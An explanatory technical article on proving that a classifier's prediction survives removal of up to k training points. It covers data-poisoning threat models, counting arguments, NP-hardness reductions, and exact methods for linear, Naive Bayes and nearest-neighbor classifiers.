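# Deciding whether a prediction survives every removal of k training points: computational hardness, exact shortcuts and provable budgets

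## What has to be decided, and how many training sets it covers

Data poisoning is the contamination of a machine-learning model's training data, usually by someone who wants the model to give wrong answers. It is a practical concern wherever the data come from strangers, for instance through crowdsourcing or online repositories, and researchers have demonstrated attacks on malware detectors and facial recognition systems. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, cite attacks that severely compromise a model's predictions with less than 1% of its training samples. Many defenses try to detect the bad examples or limit their effect. A smaller body of work tries to prove that a particular prediction would have been the same without the bad examples, whichever ones they were.

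Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, describe a model trainer who needs such a proof. The trainer has collected data from sources that may be malicious, is confident that at most k of the points are bad, and still wants to use the model's answer for a new input. The trainer can use the answer if it would be the same without the bad points, and discards it if it might change. Nobody knows which points are bad, so the trainer has to allow for every group of up to k.

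### The problem stated exactly

Let T be the training set and n the number of labelled examples in it. The removal budget k is the largest number of those examples that may be malicious. (Several papers on the subject write n for the budget, so a reader who moves between them has to convert.) The possible training sets are all the sets that result from taking at most k points out of T:

$$\Delta_k(T)=\{\,T'\subseteq T : |T\setminus T'|\le k\,\}$$

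T itself belongs to this collection, since there may have been no attack at all.

The learner L is the whole fixed procedure that turns a training set T into a model L(T), whose prediction for an input x is L(T)(x). Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, call a prediction robust when L(T′)(x) = L(T)(x) for every possible training set T′. Li and colleagues use the same definition for nearest-neighbor classifiers.

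Any tuning of settings counts as part of the learner. A nearest-neighbor classifier labels an input by a vote among the K closest training points, and it usually sets K by trying many values on the training set. Li and colleagues illustrate a case in which the bad point is not among the three nearest neighbors, but its presence shifts the best K from 3 to 5, which changes the label. A proof that held K at 3 would miss this. For a neural network, the learner also includes the starting values of the parameters and the order in which training presents the examples, so a second run with a different random seed counts as a different learner. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) holds both fixed, along with settings such as the learning rate, and limits its guarantees to those conditions.

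Removing points can model an attacker who adds them, because the user only has the training set T as it stands after the attack. If the attacker added at most k points, the clean training set is T without those points, so it is one of the possible training sets. The user cannot tell which one, but if all of them lead to the same prediction, the clean one does too. That prediction may still be wrong, because clean data can also produce a mistake. Deciding whether the predictions agree does not require the correct label, which is usually unknown for a new input.

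The stability of a result is the smallest number of removals that changes it, so a result is robust at budget k exactly when its stability exceeds k. The term comes from regression, where the result of interest is often the sign of one coefficient, such as whether more years of education go with a higher or a lower income. Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, took the idea from Broderick, Giordano and Meager, who had found several important economics studies whose statistically significant conclusions can be undone by removing less than 1% of the data. Moitra and Rohatgi's definition also allows fractions of a point to be removed. This can only lower the stability, so a lower bound on their version also holds when only whole points can be removed.

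A method that answers the yes-or-no question for any given k can also be used to find the stability. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) does this by running such a method at each budget in turn. Binary search over the budgets also works, because every set allowed at budget k is also allowed at k + 1, and it needs only about ten runs for 1,000 points.

A small example from Drews and colleagues shows how much robustness depends on the learner. Thirteen points lie on a number line. Seven are white, at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10, and six are black, at 0, 4, 11, 12, 13 and 14. A very crude learner, which is not theirs, ignores the input and always answers with the more common color, with ties going to white. It answers white, by seven to six. Removing one point can at worst produce a tie, but removing two white points turns the answer black, so the stability is 2, and the answer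 is robust at k = 1 but not at k = 2. Drews and colleagues use a decision tree with a single split, and ask about the input 5. The best split is at 10. Nine points lie on the same side of it as the input, seven of them white, so the tree answers white. After any two removals, that split is still a best one, and the input's side still has at least five white points and at most two black ones, so this prediction is robust at k = 2.

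### Adding, removing, replacing and relabelling

*Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) defines several kinds of attacker, each with a budget b. One replaces up to b examples with arbitrary others, one flips up to b labels, one adds up to b examples, one removes up to b, and one may remove up to b and then add up to b. Each definition describes how the attacker changes the clean set. A user who has only the attacked set must undo those changes to recover the clean one, which means removing examples the attacker added and adding back examples the attacker removed.

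| What the attacker did to at most k points | What the clean training set may be | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Added them | T with up to k points taken out | $\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}$ |
| Deleted them | T with up to k unknown points put back | Unlimited if features are real numbers |
| Replaced them | T with up to k points exchanged for unknown ones | Unlimited if features are real numbers |
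| Changed their labels | T with up to k labels changed, among c classes | $\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}(c-1)^i$ |

Some papers also consider bounded changes, in which the attacker may shift the features of up to k points, each by at most a set distance. There are again infinitely many possible training sets, though they all stay close to the original data.

A proof against one kind of tampering does not in general hold against another. The thirteen-point majority vote survives any single removal or addition, since either can at worst produce a tie. But relabelling one white point as black, or exchanging it for a black point, makes the vote seven to six for black. Removing a point shifts the margin by one vote and relabelling it shifts the margin by two, so the budgets are not interchangeable even for this learner.

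Relabelling and bounded changes are special cases of replacement, so a proof against replacement also covers them. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin and colleagues describe replacement as a generalization of removal too. However, their formula exchanges points one for one, so the training set always has n points and sets with points missing are not included. If a learner's behavior depends on the size of the set, its prediction could survive every replacement and still change under a removal. Anyone judging a published claim has to check which kind of tampering it covers and whether the changes are counted from the clean data or from the data in hand.

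### The number of possible training sets

There are C(n,i) ways to choose i points out of n, so the number of possible training sets is

$$|\Delta_k(T)|=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}=1+n+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}+\dots+\binom{n}{k}$$

The leading 1 stands for T itself. Some papers print the sum from i = 1, which makes it smaller by one.

For the thirteen points and k = 2, the sum is 1 + 13 + 78 = 92, and a computer can train 92 one-split trees almost instantly. For 1,000 points and k = 10, it is about 2.7 × 10²³. At a thousandth of a second per retraining, that would take more than eight trillion years, or more than eight million years on a million computers in parallel. MNIST-1-7, a standard collection of images of handwritten ones and sevens, has 13,007 training examples. At k = 192, just under 1.5% of the examples, there are about 10⁴³² possible training sets. Drews and colleagues give this figure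 to show how many training sets their tool Antidote, which proves robustness for decision trees, avoids enumerating.

The number grows in two different ways, depending on what stays fixed.

| Points n | Budget k | Share k/n | Possible training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2% | 500,501 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 8.3 × 10¹² |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ |
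| 100 | 1 | 1% | 101 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 6.6 × 10²⁴¹ |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | about 10²⁴³⁰ |

With n fixed, raising the budget from k − 1 to k multiplies the number of training sets by roughly (n − k + 1)/k, as long as k is small relative to n. For 1,000 points, that factor is about 500 for the second removal and about 99 for the tenth. With k fixed, the number is approximately nᵏ/k! for large n, so it grows as a power of n. Plain retraining is therefore practical for budgets of one or two. At a thousandth of a second each, the 500,501 cases in the table take a little over eight minutes.

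The last three rows, with the 1,000-point row at 1%, hold the share constant instead, and there the growth is exponential. If k is a fixed share p of n, no larger than one half, the number of possible training sets is about $2^{n\,h(p)}$, apart from much smaller factors, where

$$h(p)=p\log_2\frac{1}{p}+(1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

At 1%, h(p) is about 0.081, so each additional thousand training points multiplies the number of cases by roughly 10²⁴. It is often natural to suspect a fixed share of the data, since a larger collection from the same sources will tend to contain more bad points. Regression audits usually use a fixed share too. Moitra and Rohatgi note that the obvious test of whether a conclusion survives the loss of 1% of the data needs C(n, n/100) reruns of the analysis. They also note that computing the stability by brute force, with no limit on the number of removals, takes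 time proportional to 2ⁿ times a power of n.

### Verdicts and guarantees

A method for this problem may prove the prediction robust, find a counterexample (a set of at most k training points whose removal changes the prediction), or stop without deciding. The tool that Li and colleagues built labels these outcomes Certified, Falsified and Unknown. When it reports Falsified, it also returns the subset of training points that produces the different prediction.

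A method is sound if it never calls a fragile result robust, and complete if it proves every robust result robust. Either property alone is of little use, because a program can be sound by always answering "undecided" or complete by always answering "robust". An exact method is both sound and complete. Retraining on every possible training set is exact if time is unlimited. With a time limit, it is still sound but no longer complete, and the version that Li and colleagues use as a baseline returns Unknown when time runs out.

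Many practical methods give up completeness for speed. They use an approximation that includes every outcome the possible training sets could produce, plus some that none of them could. If all these outcomes have the same label, the prediction is robust. If the labels differ, the difference may come only from the approximation, so the result is inconclusive. The share of predictions that such a method proves robust is therefore a lower bound on the true share, and the remaining predictions may also be robust.

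Other methods err in the opposite direction, because they only look for counterexamples. Broderick and her coauthors' heuristic for regression estimates the influence of each point separately, removes the most influential ones together and checks whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the conclusion is not robust. Otherwise, reporting "robust" would still be unsound, because removing some other group may change the conclusion, since points can matter together even if none matters alone.

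A proof of robustness gives a lower bound on stability, and a counterexample gives an upper bound. Suppose one method proves that removing fewer than 12 points cannot change a result, and another finds 20 points whose removal does change it. The result is robust at every budget up to 11 and fragile at every budget from 20 upward. We don't yet know whether it is robust at budgets from 12 to 19.

The literature uses "verification" and "certification" inconsistently. *Abstract Gradient Training* uses "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete, and "certification" for methods that are sound but incomplete. A few months later, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues used "exact certification" in the title of a paper about a method that is both sound and complete. The word "certified" on its own therefore implies only that a method is sound.

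### Easy problems, hard problems and short proofs

Complexity theory helps determine whether an exact method can also be fast, by classifying problems according to how the work grows with the size of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of that size, such as its square or cube. Roughly speaking, polynomial-time methods are usually considered fast, while exponential growth is usually considered impractical.

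*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all groups of that size. The group size has to be part of the question, just as k is part of the question about training sets, because trying all groups takes polynomial time for any fixed size. For groups of 300, however, the exponent is 300, which makes the search impractical.

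NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a network contains a group of s mutual friends is in NP, because a list of the group's members is such evidence. coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has such evidence. Deciding whether a network has no group of s mutual friends is in coNP, because the same list would prove that the answer is "no".

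A reduction is a fast translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. For example, 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a number of true-or-false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause has three entries, as in "a or b or not c". To translate this into the friendship problem, we create one person for each entry in every clause. Two people are friends if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other, as "a" and "not a" would. If there are m clauses, a group of m mutual friends selects one entry from each clause without contradiction, and setting those entries to true satisfies the whole list. Conversely, any setting that satisfies the list yields such a group. A fast way to find groups of friends would therefore give a fast way to solve 3-SAT. Hardness proofs for robustness likewise translate a problem already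 known to be hard into a question about removing training points.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. Tens of thousands of problems have this status, including 3-SAT and the friendship problem. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, so P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, would equal NP. Whether P equals NP was still open at the beginning of December 2026, but most opinion favors P ≠ NP. Fortnow, on the blog Computational Complexity, holds that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. These classes concern the worst case, so P ≠ NP is compatible, as Fortnow also remarks, with solvers that work well on the instances people care about.

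Some older hardness results rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that 3-SAT with v variables needs at least $2^{\delta v}$ steps for some fixed δ > 0, which would rule out polynomial time and anything in between, such as $2^{\sqrt{v}}$. The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later, with a version of the result in the proof checker Lean. Moitra and Rohatgi had used the hypothesis to prove that no exact method can decide the stability of a regression with d covariates in time $n^{o(d)}$. Their bound may still be true, but it now needs a different argument. Results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected, because subexponential time can still be far more than polynomial. The refutation also doesn't speed up anything in practice. Szeider,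 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer's memory can hold an input of that size.

For training sets, the NP question is whether a counterexample of at most k points exists. Checking a proposed list of points takes one retraining without them and one prediction, which is fast if the learner is fast. In the MNIST-1-7 case, a list of at most 192 images can show that a prediction is fragile. Robustness means that no counterexample exists, so deciding it is a coNP problem. A proof of robustness has to account for all 10⁴³² possible training sets, and no short way to do that follows from the definition. Whether every problem in coNP has short proofs for its "yes" answers is another open question.

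A short proof may still exist for a particular learner. Suppose one color leads by m points in the majority vote and ties go to the leader. Then removing any m points does not change the prediction, and counting the labels once proves this, whether there are 13 points or 13 million.

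## Why no fast method works for every learner

Whether the problem is hard depends on how the effects of separate removals combine. A huge number of cases is not enough to make it hard, as the majority vote shows.

### When a single sum decides the result

Suppose that each training point i adds a fixed amount $c_i$ to a sum, and that the learner answers "yes" when the sum exceeds a threshold τ. The amount may depend on the input and on the point itself, but not on which other points are present. If the full training set gives "yes", a counterexample has to bring the sum down to τ or below, and the quickest way to do that is to take out the largest contributions. Let $c_{(1)}\ge c_{(2)}\ge\dots$ be the contributions in sorted order. The prediction is robust at budget k exactly when

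$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max(c_{(j)},0)>\tau$$

The formula takes the maximum with zero because removing a point with a negative contribution would raise the sum, so the worst-case removal leaves such points in. If the full set gives "no", the worst case instead removes the points with the most negative contributions.

For example, suppose the contributions are 8, 6, 5, 3, −4 and −7, which add up to 11, and the threshold is 0. Removing the 8 leaves 3, and removing the 8 and the 6 leaves −3, so the stability is 2. One pass down the sorted list gives both the stability and a smallest counterexample. For 1,000 points and k = 10, sorting takes about 10,000 comparisons, while plain retraining would require training on 2.7 × 10²³ sets.

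A classifier can let every training point vote for its own label, with a weight that depends only on the point's distance from the input. If there are ten classes, the leading class has a margin over each of its nine rivals, and each margin is a sum of fixed contributions from the training points. The prediction changes as soon as any rival overtakes the leader, so we can check whether it survives by sorting the contributions to each margin, with a fixed rule for ties. But if the learner also tunes the weights on the training set, removing one point changes what the others contribute, and the sorting rule no longer applies.

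### Two sums that must both cross

Sorting also fails when the result changes only if two sums cross their thresholds together. For example, suppose a lender rejects an applicant only if two scores, each a sum over the training points, are both at or below their cutoffs. The points that add the most to one score may add the least to the other.

Suppose five points contribute 3, 5, 8, 9 and 16 to the first score and 17, 15, 12, 11 and 4 to the second. The totals are 41 and 59, and the cutoffs are 24 and 36. With k = 2, removing the two points that contribute most to the first score leaves 16 and 44, so the second score is still above its cutoff. Removing the two that contribute most to the second score leaves 33 and 27, so the first score is still above its cutoff. Only removing the third and fourth points brings both scores down to their cutoffs, leaving exactly 24 and 36.

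Because each point's two contributions add up to 20, the task is equivalent to finding two of the numbers 3, 5, 8, 9 and 16 that add up to exactly 17. The general form of this puzzle is the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of n non-negative whole numbers add up to a target s. This problem is NP-complete. It remains NP-complete if the solution must use exactly k of the numbers, because adding n zeros to the list and setting k = n lets the zeros fill any unused places.

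To translate a subset-sum question into one about removals, take numbers $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and a constant M larger than all of them. Point i contributes $a_i$ to the first sum and $M-a_i$ to the second. Set the thresholds so that the result changes exactly when the removed points take at least s out of the first sum and at least kM − s out of the second. Now suppose that removing r points, with r ≤ k, changes the result, and that their numbers add up to a. Then

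$$a\ge s\qquad\text{and}\qquad rM-a\ge kM-s$$

Adding the two inequalities gives rM ≥ kM, so r must equal k. The second inequality then becomes a ≤ s, which together with the first gives a = s. Conversely, any k numbers that add up to s satisfy both conditions. A fast exact method for two sums would therefore solve subset sum, and P would equal NP.

This kind of hardness depends on large numbers. If the contributions to the first sum are whole numbers no larger than W, a computer can go through the points one at a time, keeping a table of the most that can be taken out of the second sum for each number of removals and each amount taken out of the first. Filling the table takes roughly nk²W steps, or about ten million for 1,000 points, 10 removals and contributions up to 100. If the contributions had a hundred digits, the table would be far too large. A learner that combines a few small counts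 may therefore allow an exact shortcut.

### A learner that encodes vertex cover

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can correctly decide whether a prediction is robust for every polynomial-time learner, training set, input and budget. The proof uses the vertex-cover problem, which is to decide, given a network and a number k, whether some set of at most k vertices touches every edge.

Vertex cover is NP-complete because the friendship problem can be rewritten as a vertex cover problem. Suppose we draw an edge between every two people in a group of v who are not friends. A set of s mutual friends has no edge inside it, so the other v − s people touch every edge. Conversely, if v − s people touch every edge, no edge joins any two of the remaining s, so they are all friends. A fast method for vertex cover would therefore also find groups of mutual friends fast, and so solve 3-SAT fast.

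Let each training point represent a vertex of a network, with the vertex's name and a list of its neighbors as features. The learner uses neither the labels nor the input x. It compares the points in its training set in pairs and predicts "no" if any two are adjacent, and "yes" otherwise. With n points, it compares at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so it runs in polynomial time.

If the network has at least one edge, the prediction from the full training set is "no". Removing a set R of points changes the prediction to "yes" exactly when no edge joins two of the remaining points, which means that every edge has at least one end in R. Such a set is called a vertex cover, so a counterexample of at most k points exists exactly when the network has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. Anyone with the verifier could therefore solve vertex cover by writing the network as a training set, running the verifier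 and reversing its answer.

For a triangle, the training set has three points, each listing the other two as neighbors. The learner answers "no". After any single removal, the two remaining points are adjacent, so the answer is still "no". After two removals, only one point is left, and the answer is "yes". The stability is therefore 2, which equals the size of the triangle's smallest vertex cover.

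The proof uses only one learner, so even a verifier written for that learner could not be both exact and fast on every training set. But the learner is artificial. It learns nothing about inputs, and nobody would deploy it. The proof rules out a fast exact method that works for every learner, but fast exact methods may still exist for other particular learners, as may fast methods that are sound but incomplete.

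All this depends on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which states that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a matrix. The result raised Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP by one percentage point. Even a proof that P = NP might not yield a usable verifier. Basu and Sabin (2026) note in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that such a proof need not provide a practical shortcut for code-breaking either.

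P ≠ NP also has better support than many narrower conjectures about running times. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) compares it with the 3SUM conjecture, which holds that finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, but no comparable theorem supports the 3SUM conjecture.

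### Linear classifiers

A hard case also arises with one of the most common kinds of model. A linear classifier gives each of the d features a weight, adds a constant b called the bias, and labels an input +1 or −1 according to the sign of

$$w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+b$$

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who flips training labels to get a chosen label for a particular test point. One of their examples is a loan applicant who tampers with a lender's data to get approved. They define the robustness r as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the chosen label. They prove that deciding whether r is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

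Membership in NP is the easy part to prove, because a computer given the weights and bias of a suitable classifier can check the test point's label and count the training labels that the classifier gets wrong.

The hard half is another translation from vertex cover. For a network with v vertices, every point has v + 1 features, each of which is 0 or 1. Feature i stands for vertex i, and the last feature is an extra one. The training set contains

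- a vertex point for each vertex i, with a 1 in feature i only and the label −1;
- an edge point for each edge, with a 1 in the features of its two ends and in the extra feature, and the label +1.

The test point has a 1 only in the extra feature, and the attacker wants the model to predict −1 for it. For a triangle, the construction gives six training points. The table shows the results of two sets of weights on these points, both with b = 0. The first fits the original labels, and the second fits the labels after the attacker flips vertex points 1 and 2, which form a vertex cover.

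| Point | Features | Original label | Score with weights (−1, −1, −1, 3) | Label after two flips | Score with weights (3, 3, −1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| Vertex 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1 | −1 | +1 | 3 |
| Vertex 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Edge 1–2 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | +1 | 1 | +1 | 5 |
| Edge 2–3 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| Edge 1–3 | (1, 0, 1, 1) | +1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
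| Test point | (0, 0, 0, 1) | wanted: −1 | 3 | wanted: −1 | −1 |

Every score has the same sign as its label, except the test point's score under the first set of weights, which is +1. The second set works the same way for any network, with a weight of 3 for each vertex in the cover and −1 for every other vertex and the extra feature. Each edge has at least one end in the cover, so its score is at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1.

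The attacker needs at least as many flips as the smallest vertex cover has vertices. The extra feature must have a negative weight for the test point to be classified as −1. If both ends of an edge keep the label −1, their weights are negative too. The edge point's score is then a sum of three negative numbers, which contradicts its label of +1. So for every edge, the attacker has to flip the edge point or one of its two ends. Replacing each flipped edge point with one of its ends gives a vertex cover with no more vertices than there were flips.

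This argument needs the bias b to be zero, but Gupta and colleagues allow any bias, so the printed proof has a gap. With four weights of 0.9 and b = −1, a classifier fits all six original labels and gives the test point −1, so no flips are necessary, although the triangle's smallest cover has two vertices. Adding v + 1 copies of a point whose features are all zero, labelled +1, repairs the proof. Each copy's score is b, so b cannot be negative unless the attacker flips all the copies, which takes more flips than covering the whole network. With b at zero or above, the weights of unflipped vertices are again negative, the test point again requires the sum of the extra weight and b to be negative, and the same contradiction follows. Setting b = 0.5 keeps both sets of weights in the table valid and gives the new points a positive score. The theorem therefore also holds when the bias is free.

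#### Fitting some classifier and steering a fixed one

The definition of r requires only that a suitable linear classifier exist, even if the lender's training procedure would not choose it. If the procedure always returns a classifier that fits its training labels perfectly, getting the wanted label takes at least r flips and may take more. Many practical procedures tolerate some training errors, and for those, fewer than r flips may be enough.

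Gupta and colleagues also measured how often such flips work in practice. For each test point, they flipped a set of labels that would allow a suitable classifier, then trained a new classifier on the relabelled data. The new classifier gave the wanted label for about 17% of the test points in a dataset of handwritten digits, 33% in a census dataset, and nearly all in a dataset of tweets. The theorem therefore does not settle how hard the question is for, say, logistic regression with fixed settings.

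Under this definition, the fewest labels that must be flipped to give the test point the wanted label equals the fewest points that must be removed. For any linear classifier that gives the test point the wanted label, let E be the set of training points it gets wrong. Flipping the labels in E makes the classifier fit all the data, and removing E makes it fit all the data that remain. No smaller set works for that classifier in either case, so both minimums equal the smallest size of E over all such classifiers. The theorem therefore also covers removals, and the attacker in the triangle could delete vertex points 1 and 2 instead of flipping their labels. This equality does not hold for the majority vote.

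This also yields a hard case for a fixed learner, a cautious lender who approves an applicant only if every linear classifier that fits the data would approve. Linear programming can check this in polynomial time by searching for a classifier that fits the data and refuses the applicant. On a training set built from a network with at least one edge, the lender approves the test point, and removing k training points can change that to a refusal exactly when the network has a vertex cover of at most k vertices. The lender's rule is less contrived than comparing lists of neighbors, but deciding its robustness is just as hard.

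The hardness depends on the number of features, d, which grows with the network because the construction needs one feature per vertex. If d stays fixed, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, because a flat boundary can separate n points in only about $n^d$ ways. A straight line can label 1,000 points in a plane in at most 999,002 ways, and a computer can check them all. With 100 features, there are far too many labelings to check. Least squares depends on dimension in a similar way, and the lower bound that Moitra and Rohatgi derived from the Exponential Time Hypothesis also grows with the number of covariates.

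### Naive Bayes, with one input and with several

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier for which some versions of the question are easy and others are hard. It scores each label by taking the share of training points that have the label and multiplying it, for each feature, by the share of those points that match the input on that feature. It then predicts the label with the highest score.

Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, study missing values instead of suspicious points. Each way of filling the blanks with values that occur in the data gives a possible training set, and a prediction is robust if it is the same for all of these sets. The number of sets is again exponential, but checking robustness exactly takes at most a constant factor longer than ordinary training.

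The shortcut works because a cell in a point with one label has no effect on the score of any other label. Suppose that $N$ training points have a certain label. On feature j, $E_j$ of them agree with the input and $M_j$ are blank. The label's lowest possible score comes from filling every blank with a value that disagrees with the input, and its highest from filling every blank with one that agrees. Leaving out a factor common to all labels, these scores are

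$$S^{\downarrow}=\frac{\prod_j E_j}{N^{d-1}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad S^{\uparrow}=\frac{\prod_j (E_j+M_j)}{N^{d-1}}$$

The prediction is robust exactly when one label's lowest possible score exceeds the highest possible score of every other label. For example, suppose there are two features and ten emails are labeled "spam". Six of them match the input on the first feature and one is blank, while five match on the second and two are blank. The score for "spam" is lowest when none of the blanks match, which gives 6 × 5/10 = 3. Another twenty emails are labeled "genuine". Four of them match on the first feature and two are blank, while eight match on the second and one is blank. The score for "genuine" is highest when all of the blanks match, which gives 6 × 9/20 = 2.7, so the prediction is "spam" however anyone fills the six blanks.

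Bian and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that tries 100 random fillings and labels the prediction robust if it is the same for all of them. The baseline was slower and is also unsound, because the sample can miss a filling that changes the prediction.

An attacker can blank out cells of a complete dataset to make a prediction depend on how those cells are filled in. For one input, a greedy method finds the minimum number of cells needed in polynomial time. Against a given rival label, the attacker can either raise the rival's score or lower the predicted label's score. The best way to raise the rival's score is always to increase its smallest agreement count, and each such step gains at least as much as the one before. The best way to lower the predicted label's score is always to reduce its smallest agreement count, and each of those steps gains the same amount. Because the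 first series of gains never shrinks and the second is constant, using only one kind of step is at least as good as mixing them. The method therefore tries each kind alone against each rival and keeps the option that blanks out the fewest cells.

Given several inputs, the attacker looks for the fewest blank cells that make all their predictions non-robust at once. Bian and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete for any number of features from three upward. One blank cell can affect every input that shares its value, so the smallest set of blanks for the group may differ from the smallest sets for the individual inputs combined. As with the two scores, the difficulty comes from requiring several results to change together. A user can still check one by one whether several predictions survive a given set of blanks.

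Neither result settles what happens when whole points are removed. Removing a point reduces the number of points with its label and can also change that label's agreement counts on several features.

### What hardness in the worst case leaves open

NP-completeness concerns the hardest inputs when both n and k can grow. When k is small, a search gives a quick exact answer even for the learner built from neighbor lists. The search picks any remaining edge. A vertex cover must include at least one of the edge's two endpoints, so the search tries removing each in turn and repeats with a budget of k − 1. It follows at most $2^k$ paths, or 1,024 for k = 10, regardless of the number of points.

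Other learners may not have such a search. If every training point included the whole network as a feature, the learner could work out which points were missing and change its prediction only when those were 300 mutual friends. Finding a removal that changes the prediction would then mean finding 300 mutual friends. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that the running time of any method for finding k mutual friends has an exponent that grows at least in proportion to k. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) lists this among the bounds that depended on the hypothesis, so the bound now lacks a proof.

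Good bounds can be easy to find even when the exact answer is hard. In the neighbor-list example, a fast method can choose edges one at a time, each sharing no ends with those already chosen, until no more are available. If it chooses m edges, at least m removals are necessary, because no point touches two of the chosen edges. Removing both ends of all m edges is always enough, because any edge left over could have been chosen too. The stability is therefore between m and 2m. For the triangle, m is 1, so the bounds are 1 and 2. For any removal budget below m, the lower bound proves that the prediction is robust, so the user doesn't need the exact stability.

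An NP-completeness proof also doesn't show how often hard cases occur. The training sets in these proofs encode networks, with points placed so that every edge imposes its own constraint. Real data, such as loan applications or handwritten digits, may look nothing like that but could still be hard, so the only way to find out how a solver performs on them is to run it.

Computational hardness does not guarantee protection against an attacker. The proofs concern finding a smallest counterexample, or deciding whether one fits within a budget, and an attacker may accept a larger one. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, prove that polynomial-time attacks exist against any deterministic learner that already produces some bad outcome, such as an error on a chosen input, with constant probability over the random draw of its n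 training examples. This probability can be as small as one in a thousand, and the attacker can raise it close to 1 by replacing on the order of √n examples. The replacements all have correct labels, and the attacker can choose them as the data arrive, without seeing later examples.

A vote over n coin tosses shows why about √n replacements are enough. The numbers of heads and tails typically differ by an amount on the order of √n, so an attacker who wants heads to win usually has to change only about that many tosses. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody generalize this by showing that a polynomial-time method can turn almost any random sample into a bad one with that few replacements. The share of the data replaced shrinks as the training set grows, from 1% of 10,000 examples to 0.1% of a million, ignoring constant factors. Their theorem concerns random training sets and replacements, so it doesn't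 show whether a particular prediction survives every removal of k points from the training set a user has.

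## Nearest-neighbor votes: an exact answer by counting labels

A K-nearest-neighbor classifier predicts the most common label among the K training points closest to the input. When K is fixed, it is the easiest of the common learners to check for whether a prediction survives removals. Removing points leaves the rest in the same order by distance, so after at most k removals, the K points that vote are all among the original nearest K + k. The prediction therefore depends only on the labels of those K + k points, listed in order of distance.

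Whether a point votes depends on how many closer points are present, so when a voter is removed, the next-closest point replaces it. The vote is therefore not a sum of fixed contributions, and sorting alone can't decide whether the prediction survives. In the related radius-neighbor rule, every training point within a set distance of the input votes. Removed voters are not replaced, so the sorting rule applies directly.

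### Replacements and the vote margin

If the attacker replaced points, the vote margin alone gives the stability. Gao and colleagues define the margin as the number of votes for the correct label minus the number for the strongest other label, or zero if the classifier is already wrong. They prove that the fewest replacements that make it wrong is

$$\left\lceil \frac{\text{margin}}{2}\right\rceil$$

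Replacing one training point changes at most one voter. At worst, it turns a vote for the leader into a vote for its rival, which narrows the margin by two, so fewer replacements than the formula gives cannot close the margin. Giving the rival's label to that many of the leader's voters does close it, so the formula is exact. This attack changes only labels, so an attacker gains nothing by also altering features. A user who doesn't know the correct label can use the predicted one, and the formula then gives the stability of the prediction.

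Gao and colleagues count a tie as a success for the attacker. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, rank the labels in advance and let the higher-ranked one win a tie. They prove that a prediction survives up to

$$\left\lceil \frac{s_a-s_b+t}{2}\right\rceil-1$$

poisoned points, where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the votes for the leader and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the leader wins ties between them and 0 if not. With a margin of 2, one replacement produces a tie. The stability is therefore 1 under the first convention, but 2 under the second if the leader ranks higher.

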